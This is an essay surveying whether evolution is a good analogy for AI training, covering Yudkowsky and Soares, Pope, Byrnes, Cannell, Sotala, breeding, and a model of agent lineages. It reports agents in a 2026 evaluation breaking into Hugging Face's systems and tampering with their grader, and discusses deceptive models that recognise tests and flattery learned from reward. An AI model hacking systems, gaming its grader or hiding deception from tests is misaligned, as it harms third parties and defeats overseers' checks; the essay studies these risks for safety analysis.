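Eliezer Yudkowsky relies much more heavily on the analogy with evolution in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argues that even very intensive training on an exact, simple objective doesn't produce a mind that pursues that objective, because this is what happened "in the only case we know about". He also argues that human behavior diverged from genetic fitness long after farming began, during a burst of new technology that included contraception, so good behavior in weak AI systems may reveal little about strong ones.

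Yudkowsky also argues that training corrects false beliefs, because they lead to failed predictions, but does not correct a wrong goal that happens to produce the right behavior in training. He concludes that a system's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behavior will.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, considers a squirrel that buries nuts as part of a plan to have offspring, which would require it to understand winter, hunger and mating. Squirrels had to survive winters long before any of them could understand these things, so selection favored a simple urge to bury nuts. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that "you don't get what you train for." He and Yudkowsky expect training to produce whatever drives most easily improve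 the score, and think it has already given chatbots something like an urge to flatter.

### Two ways to make the comparison

Much of the disagreement depends on which part of AI development corresponds to evolution.

| In biology | If evolution is like a training run | If evolution is like the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The training algorithm | The developer who chooses the reward and the learning rule |
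| The genome | The network's trained connections | The training code, including the reward function |
| A person's lifetime | The finished model in use | One training run |
| Fitness | The reward used in training | What the developer hopes to achieve |
| What contraception shows | A trained model can want something other than its reward | A reward can lead a learner to want something its designer didn't intend |

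Hubinger and colleagues compare evolution to a training run, and Yudkowsky mostly does too. The book's supplement compares natural selection both to the training algorithm and to the human developers.

The comparison with a designer fits the biology better, because the human genome doesn't contain an adult's values the way a trained network's connections contain what the network has learned.

### Pope's case against the analogy

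Pope argues that the analogy between evolution and AI training is weak because developers can intervene while a system is learning. They can examine it at any point in training, change the data and correct particular answers. Evolution sets up an animal's reward and learning rules, and then cannot intervene for the rest of the animal's life.

Pope also denies that contraception is a case of a trained system misbehaving in new surroundings. A woman born in 1990 learned her values in the same modern world where she uses contraception. She has much the same innate equipment as her ancestors but has had very different experiences. In AI terms, she and her ancestors are separate training runs on different data, so we should expect different results.

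Pope says a developer could repeat evolution's failure only by building an inner learner whose objective doesn't mention human values, giving it about a billion times as much learning as the outer process, and leaving it unsupervised. Pope compares this to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, from which other carmakers learn nothing about their own cars. Pope cites one AI method with nested learners. Its inner loop used only 10 to 40 times as much computing as the outer one, and later researchers got about the same performance with hardly any inner loop.

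Pope also explains the late burst in human abilities differently, attributing it to culture. For most of history, almost everything a brain learned was lost when its owner died, until culture allowed people to pass on more of what they learned. If a brain makes 1.2 billion updates in a generation and passes on only one ten-thousandth of what it learns, that still amounts to 120,000 updates for every one that selection makes. AI training doesn't lose learning on a comparable scale, so Pope sees no reason to expect a similar leap from the same cause. Pope does think AI progress could accelerate sharply in other ways, such as through AI systems doing AI research.

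### Replies to Pope

Yudkowsky expected readers to object that training can transmit more information than genes can. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this point in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of the supplement. Selection could add only a handful of bits to the human genome per generation, while training adjusts billions of connections after every batch of text.

They think this could make matters worse. With so few genes, the easiest way for evolution to make people seem like good friends was to make them care about their friends. Training has room for thousands of separate habits of speech, so it could produce an AI that talks like a friend without caring about anyone. The premise has some support from Shuvaev and colleagues' simulated cheetah, which ran more normally when a small code generated its neural network. The conclusion is much more speculative,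 since nobody knows exactly why humans evolved to care about their friends.

A simpler reply is that the comparison with a designer also has problems. People's values differ both from fitness and from whatever would bring the most reward. For example, many people believe heroin would feel wonderful but have no wish to try it. A developer therefore has to worry that the reward will differ from the intended goal, and that what the system learns to want will differ from the reward.

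Pope's point about Chicago also gives AI developers a reason for caution. If the same innate rewards produced large families in one environment and small ones in another, then a reward that worked well on last year's training data may not work on next year's. Unlike evolution, developers can watch for this and adjust, but only if they notice the change.

Pope is right that human evolution isn't a good model of a training run. But contraception is still a fair warning about rewards, because a reward that served its purpose in one environment stopped doing so in another. Marklund's example of a learner that settles for the means instead of the end shows the same danger without relying on evolution.

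### What a single case can prove

Byrnes, who also thinks evolution is a poor guide to AI training, distinguishes two claims about a system trained with a reward for some outcome X.

1. The trained system will not necessarily want X.
2. The trained system cannot possibly want X.

Byrnes accepts the first claim and rejects the second, and thinks evolution supports both judgments. Few people donate sperm or eggs, but among billions of people, somebody almost certainly understands inclusive fitness and tries to maximize it.

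The practical question is how likely a system is to fail badly if its developers take no special precautions. Byrnes declines to estimate this probability without knowing more about the learning algorithm. The evolutionary example is useful mainly as evidence against the claim that a system trained on a reward must end up wanting it.

This caution is justified even if we treat human evolution as a fair sample of all such processes. If we start by considering every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely and then observe one failure, there is a 95 percent chance that the true rate is between 16 and 99 percent, a range consistent with nearly every view in the debate.

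### Is the success of the species a success for evolution?

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, denies that evolution failed. Cannell estimates that humans have more than 10,000 times as many copies of their genes as a typical great ape species. On this view, it doesn't matter whether individuals think about fitness, and a brain that did so explicitly might have been a bad design. Cannell adds that if intelligence usually led species away from reproduction, we might expect to find the ruined cities of intelligent dinosaurs that stopped having young.

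The missing ruins aren't strong evidence, because we know of only one species that has developed advanced technology. Cannell also acknowledges that we would not be here to discuss this if our species had died out that way.

Commenters on the essay objected that selection doesn't favor large populations. It favors variants that become more common relative to others, even if the species suffers. Suppose carriers of a selfish variant always leave 1.1 offspring for every 1.0 that other members of an asexual species leave, but each additional percentage point of carriers reduces everyone's offspring by 0.3 percent. The variant would spread as fast as the imaginary fruit variant did. If the population was steady before the variant appeared, then once everybody carried it, each individual would leave on average

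$$1.1 \times (1 - 0.3) = 0.77$$

offspring, and the species would be on its way to extinction. Cannell replied that species and local groups also compete, which limits such variants. That is true, but most biologists think selection within species is usually much stronger.

Byrnes made a different objection, that the same history fits many possible goals. Evolution so far would look the same whether the goal were more DNA molecules or more copies of the information in them, in any medium. If people someday moved their minds onto computers, they might score zero on the first goal and higher than ever on the second. Cannell answered that this hasn't happened, so it can't count as a failure. That seems fair, but then past success is also poor evidence about what people would do with much more powerful technology.

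### Fitness as a measure

Byrnes (2025) reviews the debate in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* and lists a 2023 objection by Kaj Sotala among its main contributions. Sotala argued that fitness measures how strongly selection favors a trait and is not the target of selection. When soot darkened England's industrial cities, birds caught more of the pale peppered moths, and dark moths became common. Pale moths recovered after the air cleared. Selection favored dark wings and then pale ones, and fitness only measured the advantage in each case.

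By that standard, people seem to have stayed much closer to what selection favored. It favored wanting sex, caring for children and seeking allies, and people still do all three. Sotala suggests that an AI system with a constant training target might stay even closer to that target.

This usefully corrects the claim that evolution had a single goal and missed it, but it is less reassuring about AI. Someone who loves sugar has the taste that selection favored, and may still get diabetes. An AI system could likewise want exactly what its developers rewarded and still do harm, if the reward only happened to correlate with what they intended. Developers also change their rewards often, so the target is not always constant.

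### Dogs, hens and beetles

If developers choose both the reward and the surroundings, animal breeding may be a better comparison for AI training than natural selection. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, an essay responding to the 2025 book, uses dogs as its main example. People bred dogs to live with them, and most breeds rarely attack anyone unprovoked. The essay doesn't conclude that a superintelligent dog would be safe, because the dog might replace humanity with owners who had more time to play.

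Breeding can also go wrong in ways breeders don't foresee. *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, mentions chickens that breeders selected for laying the most eggs in a shared coop. Some of the selected hens were bullies that made their neighbors lay less. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, they got insects that ate larvae rather than breeding less. Garland's mice may be a milder case, since some of their extra running could be general restlessness.

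The optimist in the dialogue replies that such results surprise only people who haven't thought carefully about what they are selecting for, and that AI developers have an advantage over evolution. Evolution's only feedback was which gene variants became more common, whereas developers can specify the desired answer to billions of examples, which leaves much less room for surprises. But they can do this only where somebody knows the right answer, and they increasingly want AI systems for work that people can't easily check.

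### Prediction first, then reward

Today's language models learn in two main stages. In pretraining, a form of self-supervised learning, they learn to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Reinforcement learning then makes some responses more likely. In a child, by contrast, innate drives and prediction operate together from the beginning.

The order of the stages matters because Turner's argument depends on concepts forming after the genes have built the reward circuits. A language model already has many concepts, including death and fraud, when its developers start to reward it. The developers don't have to know where those concepts are, because the training algorithm calculates how each connection affects the result and adjusts all of them. The essay on selective breeding gives the example of models that learn to respond gently to users whose beliefs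 seem irrational, which requires some grasp of what an irrational belief is.

The developer therefore faces a different problem from the genome's. Training can reach the concept, but the reward may not distinguish the concept the developer meant from others. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that "be helpful" and "get the user to say you were helpful" fit much of the same training data. A model may understand the difference and still learn the second goal.

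Pretraining gives some protection, because developers often penalize a model for moving too far from what it learned there. In the standard version of this method, the best policy gives response $y$ a probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is its probability after pretraining, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a pretrained model flatters the user in 10 percent of its answers, and flattery earns one more point of reward than candor. With $\beta = 1$, flattery rises to 23 percent. With a weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.25$, it rises to 86 percent. But a bizarre response that began with a probability of one in a billion would need an advantage of about 5.2 points, even with the weaker penalty, to make up half of the answers.

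Training a model to imitate human writing protects well against behavior that rarely appears in that writing, but poorly against ordinary vices such as flattery and deceit. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* argues that a little reinforcement learning is fairly safe when most of a model's abilities come from imitating people. That argument weakens as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

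A recent case suggests what heavy pressure to score well might do. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, describe an OpenAI evaluation from the summer of 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents each had a cybersecurity task. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An independent investigation found that much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. It also found refusals and restraint. Nobody has established how the agents came to behave this way, so the case is consistent with Yudkowsky's concern but doesn't confirm it.

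Reasoning models may write very long chains of thought before they answer. A reader of Pope's essay asked whether this brings back the evolutionary pattern, in which a fast inner process runs for a long time under little supervision. Another commenter replied that training can respond to the contents of a chain of thought, whereas evolution can't respond to what an animal sees. A model also keeps its learned concepts when a chain of thought ends. But the reply depends partly on models reasoning in language people can read, which could change.

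### Choosing among finished models

Developers also select in a more literal sense when they compare trained models and choose which to release. For example, a company might shelve a model that proved deceptive in alignment tests and later release one that did better.

Developers choosing which trained models to copy can act on learned values far more directly than natural selection can. One premise of the original objection was that children don't genetically inherit what their parents learned. But a copy of a trained model has everything the model learned. If developers discard a deceptive model and copy an honest one, every copy starts with the honest model's habits.

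A test can select only for differences it detects. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate models are deceptive, and a test rejects 80 percent of those and 5 percent of the honest ones. Twenty deceptive and 855 honest models pass, so the deceptive share falls from 10 percent to 2.3 percent. Now suppose the deceptive models recognize the test and behave well during it, so that it rejects only 5 percent of them too. They still make up 10 percent of the models that pass. In the Price equation, the covariance between honesty and passing the test is then zero, so selection does not change the proportion of honest models.

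Developers also can't select a trait that none of their candidates has, and they may have only a few candidates. They can use a failed test to change the next round of training, which natural selection cannot do. But if they keep adjusting a model until it passes, it may learn to pass the test without having the trait the test was meant to detect.

### Lineages of agents

Brennan and colleagues built a mathematical model of how selection affects agents that have both a task and a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards either completing the task or following the rule. All the copies of an agent, which they call a lineage, face the same situation. Copies that choose the rewarded action produce a fixed number of new copies, and the rest produce none.

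Suppose the environment rewards the task 80 percent of the time, and each successful copy makes two more. If a share $f$ of the lineage chooses the task, its long-run growth factor per generation is

$$2\,f^{\,0.8}\,(1-f)^{0.2}$$

| Share of copies that choose the task | Chance that a single copy succeeds | Growth factor of the lineage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.21 |
| 95% | 77% | 1.05 |
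| 99% | 79% | 0.79 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 |

A single copy does best by always choosing the task, but a lineage in which every copy does so dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct instead. The lineage grows fastest when 80 percent of its copies choose the task, matching how often the environment rewards it. Selection can therefore maintain good conduct, but only as often as the environment rewards it. Likewise, selection favors breaking a rule as often as people reward breaking it, whether that is a fifth of the time or never.

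Brennan and colleagues compared three kinds of agent. Agents that always choose the task thrive in a test environment that rewards nothing else, and die out when conduct starts to matter. Agents that give fixed weights to task and conduct do better, but if they give the task any positive weight, a valuable enough task will outweigh any rule. Agents that learn from experience how often people reward each choice come to match those frequencies, which Brennan and colleagues call socialization.

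Later training can undo what an agent learned earlier. For example, an agent might break a rule as often as it estimates that doing so is rewarded, starting as if it had seen one case for and one against. After 98 cases in which people rewarded keeping the rule, it would break the rule 1 percent of the time. If it then trained in an environment that rewarded only the task, 10 cases in which breaking the rule was rewarded would raise this to 10 percent, and 98 would raise it to 50 percent. An agent with twice as much early experience would need twice as many cases to reach 50 percent, but one that remembered only the last 50 cases would need just 25.

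A built-in prohibition can't erode in this way, but it also can't improve if it turns out to be mistaken. Brennan and colleagues think prohibitions make the most sense where a single violation could be disastrous and people are confident that the rule is right.

The model is far from current practice. Developers usually choose one set of trained connections and run many copies of it, instead of letting each successful copy multiply. The optimal mixture also depends on every copy facing the same situation and on failures leaving no copies. Brennan and colleagues tested some of their ideas on small neural networks, and say the results don't establish how large language models behave. But their warning about later training applies widely, because an AI that learned good conduct early may then go through a lot of training that rewards only finished tasks.

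The results also depend on who does the selecting. In *The Selfish Machine*, a response to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich argue that even ruthless competition between companies need not favor selfish AI systems, because people plan which systems to build and keep. Farmers have likewise selected gentle cattle for thousands of years. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems could be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision. Selection would then favor whatever led to more copies, whether or not people wanted it.
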